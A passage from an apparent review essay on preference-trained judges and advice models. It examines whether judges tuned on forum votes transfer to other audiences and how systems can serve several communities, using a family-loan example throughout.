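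Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, objected to the project as well as to the model's mistakes. They argue that the data shows what some people think, but the model outputs judgments about what is right or wrong. Averaging the crowdworkers' answers makes a common opinion look like a rule. Unlike a model, a person can explain a judgment and take responsibility for it. They want researchers to concentrate on present uses of the technology and on making its developers accountable.

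Jiang and colleagues replied that they had never meant Delphi to be a moral authority. They describe its output as a prediction of what people would say, and its purpose as making AI systems more aware of human norms. Systems trained on ordinary text pick up moral attitudes anyway, so avoiding the subject doesn't make them neutral. In the 2025 version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, they say that the model predicts the judgments of US participants and concede that it has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases.

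The reply works well for Delphi as a research tool, since predicting an opinion doesn't require endorsing it. It works less well for the website, where a visitor who typed in a dilemma got a verdict and could easily miss the disclaimer. An advice model always has this problem. Its developer can test the prediction that voters on this forum would probably upvote the repayment plan, but the woman reads "You should ask him for $150 a month" and will take it as advice, even if the documentation describes it as a prediction.

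Jiang and colleagues base their method on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to build moral principles up from people's judgments. But Rawls wanted the considered judgments of competent people, made calmly and with knowledge of the facts. A crowdworker reading one line about a stranger, or a Reddit user scrolling through a thread, doesn't come close to that standard, though experts with time to think might.

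### Experts are an audience too

A developer who replaces voters with a panel still has to ask whose opinions the judge will copy. The jury theorem's 90 percent figure for three experts holds only if they err independently. If all three are debt counsellors who took the same course and apply the same rule of thumb, they will often make the same mistakes, and the panel may be little better than one counsellor.

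Professions also attract and train people with particular aims. A debt counsellor's job is to get debts repaid in an orderly way, and a counsellor whose agency earns fees from repayment plans has a further reason to favour those plans. A family therapist would probably give more weight to the brother's feelings. A counsellor who grew up in a family where siblings share money might not think of the $3,000 as a debt at all. Even if three people from one agency agree completely, their agreement doesn't show that anyone else should agree with them.

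Existing expert datasets have this problem to different degrees. LMCA mostly reflects one rater's standards. HealthBench's physicians had worked in many countries, which protects against the habits of a single health system but not against habits that physicians share everywhere, such as paying more attention to a missed diagnosis than to the cost of another appointment.

Still, a panel has one large advantage over a forum, because the developer knows who is on it. The developer can record each person's training, country and employer, and invite somebody who is likely to disagree. For the loan question, the debt counsellor and the family therapist could rank the three answers separately, write down their reasons and then read each other's. If the counsellor changes her mind because the therapist noticed that the brother might have lost his job, they had disagreed about the facts, and a larger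 panel might have noticed the possible job loss sooner. If they agree on the facts but still rank the answers differently, adding ten more counsellors would outvote the therapist without resolving the disagreement.

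## Does a judge tuned on one audience work for another?

Suppose a debt charity wants to use a judge trained on votes from the forum where the woman asked about her $3,000 loan. Many of the charity's clients have never used the forum. The judge should still work for them if it has learned to recognise replies that answer the question and contain no mistakes, but it may rank replies to them badly if it has mainly learned that the forum's voters like firm repayment plans. The charity can't find out which it has learned by testing it on held-back threads from the same forum, so it has to test the judge on something else.

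### Changing one thing at a time

The charity can change one condition, keep the rest the same and measure how much accuracy falls.

| What changes | What stays the same | Test for the loan forum's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Forum, style and period | Threads about leases on the same forum |
| Audience | Questions and answers | People from outside the forum rank the same replies |
| Writing style | The advice itself | Someone rewrites the replies in a more formal tone |
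| Period | Forum and topic | Threads about family loans from three years later |

Changing only one condition is hard. Different members may vote on lease threads and family threads. Over three years, both the law and a forum's membership can change. Rewriting a reply can change how people respond to the same advice, as in Lu's experiment, so the old votes may be the wrong labels for rewritten replies.

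Accuracy can also fall because the new comparisons are harder. Suppose the judge matches the forum's choices 70 percent of the time and the clients' choices 64 percent of the time. If a second judge trained on the clients' rankings matches the clients' choices only 65 percent of the time, training on the forum's votes instead lowers accuracy by 1 point. If the second judge matches them 72 percent of the time, the difference is 8 points.

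The judge of philosophical arguments still outperformed the untuned model when researchers reworded the critiques. Goyal and colleagues' pooled judge nearly matched 15 separate judges, but it was trained on votes from every subreddit in the test, so the result doesn't show how it would do with a new audience.

### From forum votes to chat preferences

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence of transfer. They trained one copy each of a 7-billion-parameter model on Reddit, Quora and StackExchange, using 800,000 preference pairs per copy. They trained another only on StackExchange's mathematics forum. They labelled the pairs by the net-vote rule, and on StackExchange they counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote.

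The judges were tested on choices people had made between two chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena, a public website. They were also tested on picking correct answers and on RewardBench, a public test that covers chat, reasoning and safety. The figures are percentages, and guessing would score about 50.

| Source of votes | Chat preferences | Correct answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
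| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |

The mathematics judge predicted chat preferences as well as the general StackExchange judge. A judge trained only on the programming forum scored 63.3, and one trained on the other 170 or so forums scored 62.7. The topic of the training data made almost no difference, and Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences are "domain-agnostic".

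This is a fair conclusion about topics. But the StackExchange forums have similar rules and probably share many members, so the comparison changes the topic while keeping much of the audience. The scores are also modest, since even the study's best judge on this test, a much larger model with further training on other preference data, scored only about 68 percent.

The 7.7-point gap between StackExchange and Reddit might reflect a difference in audience, but the two sites also differ in their topics, moderation and typical answers, and one site's votes may simply be less reliable. To check reliability, the team discarded Quora and StackExchange pairs where the votes didn't match an existing reward model's ranking. This improved the Quora judge on every benchmark but made less difference to the StackExchange judge, which the team takes as a sign that StackExchange's data is more reliable.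 However, the filter also removes any taste that the reward model doesn't capture, so the Quora result could equally mean that Quora's voters have more unusual tastes.

### Why more votes did not improve predictions of taste

In the team's larger runs, with up to 15 million StackExchange pairs, more votes made judges better at spotting flaws but not at predicting subjective preferences. The judges' errors soon levelled off or increased on all three tests of subjective preference, which used choices from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and labels from GPT-4.

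Wang and colleagues partly blame style. Early in training, a judge picked the preferred answer 82 percent of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 57 percent when it was the shorter. With more data, the judge got better at pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, which would lower its score wherever people do favour long answers.

They tested the explanation by letting length and formatting help to predict each choice:

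P(A over B) = sigmoid(α × difference in judge's scores + β × difference in style)

They fitted α and β to people's choices. The corrected predictions still didn't improve with more training data, though they should have if the judges' weaker preference for long answers were the whole problem. With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three tests. On HelpSteer2 the correction made hardly any difference, and more data didn't help there either. Style therefore explains some of the differences between judges but not why more data didn't help, which the team calls an open question.

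A judge with 7 billion parameters scored 65.5 percent on the Chatbot Arena choices after training on about 800,000 pairs from a public preference dataset, compared with 62.8 percent after training on the same number of StackExchange pairs. People's choices may be partly random, which would limit any judge, but there was more to learn about these users than the StackExchange judge had picked up. Perhaps a judge learns widely shared standards fairly quickly and much of what remains is specific to each audience, though nobody has tested this directly.

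Another result from the study fits this idea, since the best amount of training depended on what the grader was told to value. The team had the judges choose the best of 256 drafts, and an AI grader scored the choices under two sets of instructions. One told it to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, and the other told it to decide which answer people would prefer. The largest judge's choices kept improving until it had trained on about 10 million pairs under the first set, but were best after only 600,000 under the second.

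Broad votes are still a useful starting point for a developer with few ratings. With 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, starting from the judge trained on StackExchange raised the largest model's accuracy on the Chatbot Arena choices from 62.2 to 65.5 percent. With 800,000 pairs from the other dataset, the gain was smaller, from 67.6 to 68.3 percent. The charity could try the same approach with a few thousand ratings from its own clients.

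### From engineering answers to cooking answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested a narrower change of topic in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They tuned models on pairs from AskEngineers, one of the subreddits in the Stanford dataset, and tested them on AskCulinary, its cooking counterpart. The models gave advice rather than judging it, and a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, compared each of their answers with the reply that the forum's voters had preferred.

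The team says the change of topic left helpfulness largely unaffected, because the win rates on the engineering and cooking forums were close. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO on engineering data, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters won 64 percent of the engineering comparisons and about 62 percent of the cooking ones. But these results look different once the scores before tuning are taken into account. The table also includes the team's summarisation test, in which models trained on summaries of Reddit posts summarised news articles.

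| Llama's win rate | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering answers (used for tuning) | 54.6% | 64.0% | 9.4 |
| Cooking answers | 61.4% | about 62% | less than 1 |
| Reddit summaries (used for tuning) | 45.0% | 89.9% | 44.9 |
| News summaries | 16.0% | 58.1% | 42.1 |

Before tuning, Llama did better on the cooking comparisons than on the engineering ones. Tuning it on engineering answers improved its results on engineering but barely changed them on cooking. A second model, OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, improved on neither forum, so this finding rests on Llama alone.

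In the summarisation test, tuning improved Llama almost as much on news as on Reddit, and the gap between the two grew only from 29 points to 32. The team treats the 32-point gap as a sign that Llama had specialised too much in Reddit, but much of the improvement may have come from learning to write a summary. OLMo did specialise in one version of the test, gaining 46 points on Reddit and 28 on news.

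Karouzos and colleagues also noticed that GPT-5-nano accepted cooking answers written the way an engineer would write them. In one example, someone asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey. The model tuned on engineering answers wrote that the vegetables stop fat from smoking and the bird from sticking, while a model whose training included cooking answers wrote about stock and gravy. The engineering model's answer also included another invented life story, about once catching an oven fire early.

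The team then told the grader to prefer a professional cook's manner and to penalise engineering jargon. The engineering-tuned model's win rate on cooking questions fell from 61.5 to 57.6 percent, which the team takes as evidence of a mismatch in style. But the win rate also fell by 3.5 points for a model fine-tuned only on cooking replies, compared with 3.0 points for one fine-tuned only on engineering replies. A style learned from engineering replies therefore can't be the only reason for the drop.

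### A remedy that made the output less varied

The highest cooking scores came from synthetic preference pairs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote answers to cooking questions, and the team labelled each answer better than the human reply. DPO on these pairs raised the smaller Llama's win rate to 75.5 percent, or 79.0 percent with the cook's instructions.

This result doesn't show that the model learned what cooks like. No cook supplied any of the labels, and the worse reply in every pair was a human's. GPT-5-nano chose the large model's answer in 97.5 percent of a sample of the cooking pairs, and it also graded the final test. The result may largely reflect GPT-5-nano's tendency to choose the large model's writing.

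Training on the synthetic pairs also made the output much less varied. The team measured this only for summaries, with 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. On its measure of variety in meaning, the summaries scored 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit data, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences and 0.07 after DPO on the synthetic pairs. About 10 percent of the summaries from models trained on synthetic pairs followed one template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2 percent of human summaries.

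If advice became equally uniform, any judge would be less able to serve a second audience. If all sixteen of an adviser's drafts propose a repayment plan, the judge can't choose one that suggests a phone call, even if it correctly predicts that this client would prefer a call.

### Moving judges between preference datasets

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests judges directly, using three public datasets about helpful answers and three about harmless ones. For each dataset, a small model learned from the correct labels on half of the training data and then labelled the other half. A model with 8 billion parameters learned from the small model's labels. The researchers then tested the larger model on the dataset it had trained on and the other two of the same kind.

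A Llama judge trained on the UltraFeedback dataset beat the small model by 1.7 points on UltraFeedback itself, 5.8 on a second dataset and only 0.6 on the third. Across both model families, judges trained in the ordinary way beat the small model in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets. The word "fail" in the paper's title is therefore rather strong for these judges, although beating a small model is not a demanding test.

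Judges trained on correct labels set a stricter standard. The ordinary judges fell short of it by an average of 1.0 point on the dataset they had trained on and 6.4 points on the others. The researchers attribute about 1.2 of the 6.4 points to the small model's labelling errors, which implies that the remaining 5.2 or so come from training on a different dataset and would persist even with better labels.

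The researchers also tried to keep each judge's internal representation of answers close to the original model's. This reduced the 6.4-point shortfall to about 5.5 points. In one run, it increased training time by about 14 percent. The researchers caution that the datasets differ in several ways, so the loss can't be attributed entirely to the change of audience.

### Training a judge to ignore the domain

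Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a remedy called DIAL for developers who have labels in one domain but only unlabelled text in another. DIAL adds a second output to the judge, called a critic, which learns to tell the two domains' texts apart. Training changes the judge's internal representation until the critic can no longer do this easily. At the same time, the judge learns to predict preferences from the labelled pairs. In simplified form, the judge reduces

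total loss = preference loss on labelled pairs + distance between the two domains' representations

If a good Korean answer ends up with much the same representation as a good English one, the judge can score it without any Korean labels. But the critic could pair up the wrong features, and Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that a judge could match the two domains while relying on a misleading clue.

The tests compared a 2-billion-parameter judge with one trained only on the labelled domain and one trained on labels from the new domain. The first two tests used LegalAdvice and two other subreddits in the Stanford dataset.

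| Change | Labelled domain only | DIAL | Labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites to original Reddit text | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten safety examples to a full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

In the language test, DIAL did about as well as training on translated pairs with their labels. It improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of subreddit and language. It was much less successful with the essays, where the text changed more.

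But the language test has a serious limitation for a charity with a new audience. The team machine-translated the Reddit comments and kept the original votes, without asking Thai speakers, for example, which advice they preferred. A judge that does well in Thai has therefore learned to rank Thai text as Reddit's voters ranked the English text. The formal rewrites also kept the original votes.

Wu and Choudhury prove a limit on the error in the new domain:

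error in new domain ≤ error in labelled domain + (K / 2) × distance between the domains

Here K limits how quickly the judge's score can change as the text changes. The proof assumes that one true ranking applies in both domains. Suppose the charity's clients read the same replies as the forum's voters but reverse 40 percent of the voters' preferences. The distance between the two sets of text is zero, so the formula would put the judge's error for the clients no higher than its error for the forum. This would be wrong because the difference is between the people, and nothing in the judge's input reflects it.

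### A test that changes only the people

None of these four studies had different groups of people rank the same advice. Elle's comparison with 60 demographic groups kept the questions the same, but it used opinion surveys and general-purpose judges whose training audience was unclear. A test of audience overfitting would take a judge trained on one known community and score it against several groups' rankings of the same answers.

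To test the loan forum's judge, the developer could take 480 questions that were left out of its training data, each with two answers. Forum members, adults who don't use the forum, debt counsellors, and people whose families share money would all compare the same answers, shown in random order and without vote scores.

The forum members have to rate the answers again, because their existing votes also reflect when each answer was posted and how others had already voted. If the developer compared members' old votes with everyone else's new ratings, they could mistake an effect of the method for a difference between the groups.

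The developer would then score the model against each group's majority choice, before and after tuning. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Before tuning | After tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Adults who don't use the forum | 61% | 66% | +5 |
| People whose families share money | 62% | 55% | −7 |
| Debt counsellors | 63% | 65% | +2 |
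| Average | 61.5% | 64% | +2.5 |

The average score has risen, but the lowest group score has fallen from 60 to 55 percent, and the untuned model would serve people whose families share money better. A developer who reported only the average would miss this. The 5-point gain for adults outside the forum suggests that the judge has also learned something more general, or at least a taste that many people share with the forum.

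A low score may reflect disagreement within a group rather than audience overfitting, because no single ranking will suit people who often disagree with each other. Several people from each group should therefore rate every pair, so that the developer can see how often they agree. The drop in score after tuning is stronger evidence of overfitting, because the group and the answers are the same in both columns.

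The test doesn't have to be very large. If the tuned and untuned models choose differently on 30 percent of the pairs, 480 pairs give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7-point fall in one group. With five raters per pair, that is 2,400 judgments per group.

The worst group's score is the lowest of several uncertain numbers, so it can be low by chance. If the judge's true accuracy were 64 percent in each of eight groups, the lowest measured score would typically be about 61 percent. The developer should test the apparent worst group on fresh questions before concluding that the judge works poorly for that group.

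Repeating the test with questions about leases would show whether the problem is limited to one topic. If the judge's accuracy for people whose families share money drops on loans but not on leases, the judge has probably learned forum members' views about family and money. If it drops on both, the cause is probably more general, such as the tone of advice that forum members prefer.

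## Can one system serve several audiences?

A judge trained on pooled votes gives each answer one score, so it can't rank the repayment plan first for one audience and the phone call first for another. A developer could train a separate judge for each audience, but many audiences have too few votes for that. The usual alternative is to train one model on everybody's votes, with each vote labeled by who cast it.

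Suppose 70 percent of the voters on one forum prefer the phone call to the repayment plan, while 70 percent on another forum prefer the plan. If both forums supply the same number of votes, a judge trained on the pooled votes scores the two answers equally. A judge given the forum as an input can fit both sets of votes by scoring the phone call 0.85 higher than the plan for the first forum and 0.85 lower for the second.

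### Naming the community

*ComPO* puts the subreddit's name before each question during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO loss keeps its form, but each log-ratio depends on the community as well as the question. Two communities can therefore give the same pair of answers opposite labels without the labels cancelling out.

The team collected 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits about finance, science, history, politics and gender. Within each subject, they looked for forums that cover similar topics but whose members vote differently, such as one for general money advice and one for people who want to retire early. They labelled the pairs with the timestamp rule and kept only those in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score.

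Telling a judge the subreddit raised its accuracy by amounts ranging from 0.1 points in science to 1.2 points in gender. The team then trained advisers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and asked GPT-4 which of two answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit. The team also gave the trained adviser the name of a random subreddit on the same subject instead of the correct one.

| Subject | Right name beats DPO without names | Wrong name beats right name |
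|---|---|---|
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Giving the adviser the wrong forum's name did the most harm in politics, where the forums' values differ sharply, and the least in finance. The adviser had clearly learned to use the name, but some of the harm may have come from answers that strayed off the subject, since a biology question could be paired with the name of a physics forum.

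The benefit looks smaller in other comparisons. Against a model with supervised fine-tuning only, DPO without names won 58.2 percent of the finance comparisons and DPO with names won 58.4 percent. In history, the version without names did slightly better, by 65.4 to 64.8 percent. If names made the answers much better suited to each forum, the version with names should have had a clearly higher win rate here too.

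People preferred the answers from the model with names 46.5 percent of the time and the other model's answers 37.1 percent of the time, with the rest tied. They were guessing what a subreddit would upvote. Of these people, 42 percent weren't even occasional users of the subreddit they judged and had instead spent five to ten minutes browsing it.

Naming the forum helped less when the question already made clear which forum it came from. A question about a brother and $3,000 could appear almost anywhere, so a name should help there. But a name is useful only if the model was trained on that community's votes, and the debt charity's clients have no subreddit from which to collect them.

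### Weighing what a community likes

A developer also cannot tell from a name what the model has learned from it. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes a community by how much weight its voters give to each of 19 attributes of a comment. Nine concern style, such as formality, humour, directness and empathy. The other ten are basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement.

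To teach a model what directness is, the team had a large Llama model rewrite comments at several levels of directness while keeping the content the same. A small model then learned to tell which of two versions was more direct, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The team did this for all 19 attributes. The judge reads a thread and a comment, gives each attribute a relevance r, and turns these into weights:

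weight of attribute i = e^(r_i) / (sum of e^(r_k) over all 19 attributes)

If directness has a relevance of 2, empathy 1 and the rest 0, directness gets a weight of 0.27, empathy 0.10 and each of the others about 0.04. The judge mixes the small models' internal representations in these proportions and adds the result to its own representation of the comment. During training, the team removed this extra information more and more often, so that the finished judge could work without the 19 small models.

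The team tested the judge on 45 subreddits, and again on comments from January 2023, after the 2022 training data:

| Judge | 45 subreddits | Later comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.9% | not reported |
| Standard Bradley-Terry judge | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| Judge that also uses posting times | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |

Li and colleagues report a relative improvement of 46.6 percent over GPT-4o, or 27 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from training on votes, since their judge scored 83.7 percent without any attributes and adding them raised the score by 1.2 points. The large drop on later comments suggests that every trained judge had relied partly on things that soon go out of date, such as running jokes or current topics.

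The main advantage is that a developer can inspect the weights. They were high for supportiveness in a forum for people raised by narcissists, for sarcasm in one about malicious compliance, and for verbosity in AskHistorians. But a weight shows how much an attribute matters, not whether voters like or dislike it. The team's own check gave weak support, since verbosity's correlation with votes was 0.12 in AskHistorians and −0.06 in a forum for animated images. None of the 19 attributes covers whether a comment is true, a gap Li and colleagues acknowledge.

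### Using what a community lets stand

Some communities have no usable votes, and asking members to rate answers about a painful subject could do harm. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) use only the text that a community has left in place. They assume that members ignore or remove replies that don't fit, so the remaining replies cluster around what the community finds normal.

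Their method, DGRO, turns every post and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For a new question, it finds the 150 most similar past posts and collects the replies to them. A candidate reply scores highly if many of those replies lie close to it:

score = log of the average of e^(−distance² / 2σ²) over the collected replies

σ sets how quickly the influence of a past reply fades with distance. Suppose σ is 1 and there are only three past replies, at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from the phone call. Their average influence is 0.54, which gives the phone call a score of −0.6. An unusual suggestion at distances of 2, 2 and 3 has an average of 0.09 and a score of −2.4. DGRO therefore labels the phone call as preferred, and the developer trains the adviser on such pairs with ordinary DPO.

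On seven subreddits from the Stanford dataset, the density score matched the voters' choice in 57 percent (AskCulinary) to 72 percent (AskHistorians) of pairs. A judge trained on votes matched it in 65 to 80 percent. Comparing each candidate with 1,000 random replies instead of replies to similar posts lowered the density score's range to 49 to 68 percent, so what counts as a normal reply depends on the question.

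These are good results for a method that isn't given any votes. But the collected replies included both winners and losers, so "accepted" meant little more than that somebody had posted the reply and it met the dataset's minimum score. The method's score measures how typical a reply is, so the first reply to suggest that the woman's brother might have lost his job would score poorly.

Gerard and Volkova then applied DGRO to eating-disorder support groups on three platforms and to Russian-language groups that document a conflict. Three language models, acting as judges, chose DGRO's replies over those of a model fine-tuned on the same text 54 to 58 percent of the time. (The paper's text gives 58.8 percent for the Reddit group, but the results table gives 53.8.) The criteria were relevance and authenticity, meaning how much a reply sounded like the community, so a reply that encourages someone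 to skip meals could count as entirely authentic in some of the eating-disorder groups.

The researchers warn that DGRO copies harmful norms along with harmless ones, that it gets no signal from silent readers or people who have left, and that a coordinated group could manipulate it. They recommend treating it as a tool for analysis until a community has agreed to its use and has a way to object.

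### How well general models do

Developers can also describe a community to a general model instead of training the model. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested this on 12,149 Reddit questions from 6,919 communities. A language model summarised each community's values and way of talking from its popular posts and comments. Seventeen models then read the summary and predicted which of about four comments the community had preferred.

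The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3 percent of the time, while guessing would give about 25 percent. GPT-4o scored 38.6 percent and Grok-4 37.3 percent. Ranking all the comments was harder, and no model's average Kendall's tau exceeded 0.17. The correct answers come from vote scores, which also depend on timing, so even somebody who knew a community well would get some wrong. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

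GPT-4o matched a set of preferences to the right community 84 percent of the time. It kept 92 percent of that accuracy when Lin and Wei hid how popular each comment was, so it had mostly recognised the community from what people were talking about.

Models also did worse on small communities, which are probably the ones that most need a description. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 people rate each answer. Ratings from language models and reward models agreed much less with people's ratings when people disagreed among themselves, so models are least reliable on questions where it matters most who is asking.

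### Three ways to handle disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to deal with people who disagree, and matching each community is only one of them. Each would produce a different answer for the woman who lent her brother $3,000.

**Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or large parts of the population would agree with it. The adviser would tell the woman that she could ask for $150 a month, ring her brother first or write the money off, and would explain that the choice depends on whether she needs the money and whether he can pay.

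**Steerable pluralism** means faithfully adopting a viewpoint that somebody has chosen. If the woman asks how a family that shares money would see it, the adviser might tell her to ring him and ask what he needs. *ComPO* is a form of this that uses a subreddit's name to specify the viewpoint.

**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a particular population would. If 50 percent of the forum favours the phone call, 35 percent the plan and 15 percent the write-off, the adviser gives each recommendation to about that share of the people who ask the same question.

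For advice, the Overton form seems the best default. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for this purpose because a range of views encourages people to think before they act. Distributional pluralism is more useful for simulating a population, such as when testing a survey. Someone who asks such a model for advice only once could get an unusual answer, even if the model's answers are representative overall.

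Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. If the adviser includes too many, it gives false balance, for example by presenting a wrong legal deadline as one opinion among several. Answers that cover several views are also longer and take more effort to read. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), some researchers think ordinary training already produces some of this pluralism, because long chatbot replies tend to include a few perspectives.

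Developers can also aim for this directly. In a system called Modular Pluralism, several models, each trained on one community, comment on a question, and another model merges their comments. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to produce the range of views by itself, so the other models don't have to be run.

Steering is hard to check because an adviser can reach the expected answer without using the viewpoint it was given. For example, an adviser told to answer "as a family therapist" might recommend the phone call only because it recommends phone calls to everybody. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports this problem in models meant to follow organisations' policies. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed widely in how closely their decision process followed the policy.

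*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a developer must specify whose judgments define success. Its review of the field identifies room for research on the range of reasonable answers within one group. The debt charity might want to capture that range, because its clients may all reject the write-off but disagree about how firmly to ask for the money.

### Ranking by agreement across groups

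If a system can show only one answer, the developer can favour one that opposing groups both accept. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, a 2025 study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls this bridging-based ranking. Its simplest version, max-min agreement, ranks each answer by its approval in the group that likes it least. With invented approval rates for the loan question:

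| Answer | Forum members (80% of voters) | People whose families share money (20%) | All voters | Lower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment plan | 80% | 35% | 71% | 35% |
| Phone call | 65% | 70% | 66% | 65% |
| Write-off | 30% | 45% | 33% | 30% |

The plan wins the pooled vote, but the phone call wins under max-min agreement, because at least 65 percent of each group approves of it. The rule uses the same idea as testing a judge on its worst-served group, and applies it to every question.

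Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, does this without asking people which group they belong to. Roughly speaking, it shows a note only if people on both sides of the political spectrum find it helpful. In simplified form, it fits

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's general appeal + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its ratings and its general appeal stays low. General appeal rises when both sides like the note, because their leanings can't account for that agreement. To fit such a model, a developer needs to know how each person voted. Reddit doesn't publish individual votes, but a forum's owner could fit the model.

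An answer that both groups approve of can still be unhelpful or wrong. "Talk to him and see how you both feel" might get 75 percent approval from each group and beat all three answers while telling the woman almost nothing. Both groups may also approve of the same factual mistake. I expect the method to work better for removing answers that one group finds offensive than for finding the most useful answer.

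### Preferences from many countries

All of these methods need data that shows how people differ, but most preference data comes from English speakers in rich countries. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, drew on people from 75 countries, though over 40 percent of them were from the US or UK.

Recruiting a wider range of people doesn't help if the answers they choose from are too alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among four answers to everyday requests, selected to range from traditional to secular or from emphasising security to emphasising self-expression. Every country had many people on each side of both divides. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression, so they matched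 only 41 percent of people's preferences.

This limits what a judge can learn. If somebody grieving would like a religious reply and all four options are secular, their choice can't reveal that preference. When the team drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent. The team used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. A developer who gathers ratings for the loan question should include both the phone call and the write-off among the options.

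In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from existing surveys instead. They had language models turn the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 invented dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. An answer that puts family before work might become a dilemma about turning down a promotion.

Researchers tuned a Llama model separately for each of five countries with DPO. On a different set of cultural measures, the gap between the model's answers and the country's scores shrank by 16 percent for Japan and 28 percent for India. Evaluators in India and Japan chose the tuned model's answer as more typical of their country about 71 to 72 percent of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58 percent, which could be chance. The researchers picked questions on which the two models differed most, so the difference would be smaller in ordinary use.

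The tuned models were still much more alike than the countries are. After DPO, they kept only about 18 percent of the variation between countries, compared with 30 percent after supervised fine-tuning. DPO seems to have pulled all five models toward a similar style of answer. The evaluators also judged what was typical of their country, and a person may well want advice that isn't typical.

### Who chooses the audience?

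A model that faithfully follows a community's norms will also follow its worst ones. If Kim and colleagues had labelled their threads by forum, the labels could have kept the unethical forum's tips out of other people's answers, but anyone who typed that forum's name would have got a model tuned to give advice on petty fraud. The survey data raises the same problem. When a respondent thought that men have more right to a job than women, Agarwal and colleagues generated replies defending this view, and they leave others to decide what to do with those replies.

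The usual reply is to set limits that no community can override. Sorensen and colleagues propose allowing customisation only within such limits. An adviser could refuse to help anybody threaten a relative, whichever forum they name, and still vary its advice by community on whether to ask for the money back. It matters when the limits are applied, because a filter that runs on the finished answer doesn't depend on what the community taught the adviser.

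But limits also reflect somebody's values. In the *PLURAL* experiment, tuning barely changed the models' answers about gender equality, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may have prevented a larger change. Some people will see that as protection, and others as one culture overruling another. The case for a limit is strongest when the advice would harm somebody who has no say in it, such as the brother, or when it contains a checkable factual error. It is weaker when the limit only protects the woman from a choice other people dislike.

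A label can also mislead an adviser about an individual. If most people whose families share money prefer the phone call, an adviser given that label may recommend the call more confidently than an adviser without it, even to someone who doesn't prefer it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels hide differences among the people they describe, and Elle found that reward models can systematically favour harmful stereotypes. In an experiment by Lin and Wei, a model given only one of a person's group identities agreed with a model given the full profile less than half the time. The model with the full profile also predicted people's survey answers better.

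This is a good reason not to guess the audience from somebody's country, name or writing style. The simplest alternative is to ask. The woman could choose to hear from a debt counsellor, people who have lent money to relatives, or people whose families share money. She knows her family, and she can change her mind after reading the answer.

Letting her choose a group brings back the risk of flattery, since she may pick whichever one will tell her she is right. She may also not know which groups would have something useful to say. The adviser could reduce both problems by summarizing a range of reasonable answers, in a sentence or two each, and letting her ask for more about any of them. She would at least see the case for ringing her brother before choosing advisers who would tell her to demand the money.

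Sometimes the person asking can't choose the audience, as when a charity puts one adviser on its website. The charity then has to choose, and it should tell users which audience it picked. It can test whether an audience label helps by asking clients to compare answers written with the right label, a wrong label and no label. If clients don't prefer the answers written with the right label, the label adds little beyond a stereotype.
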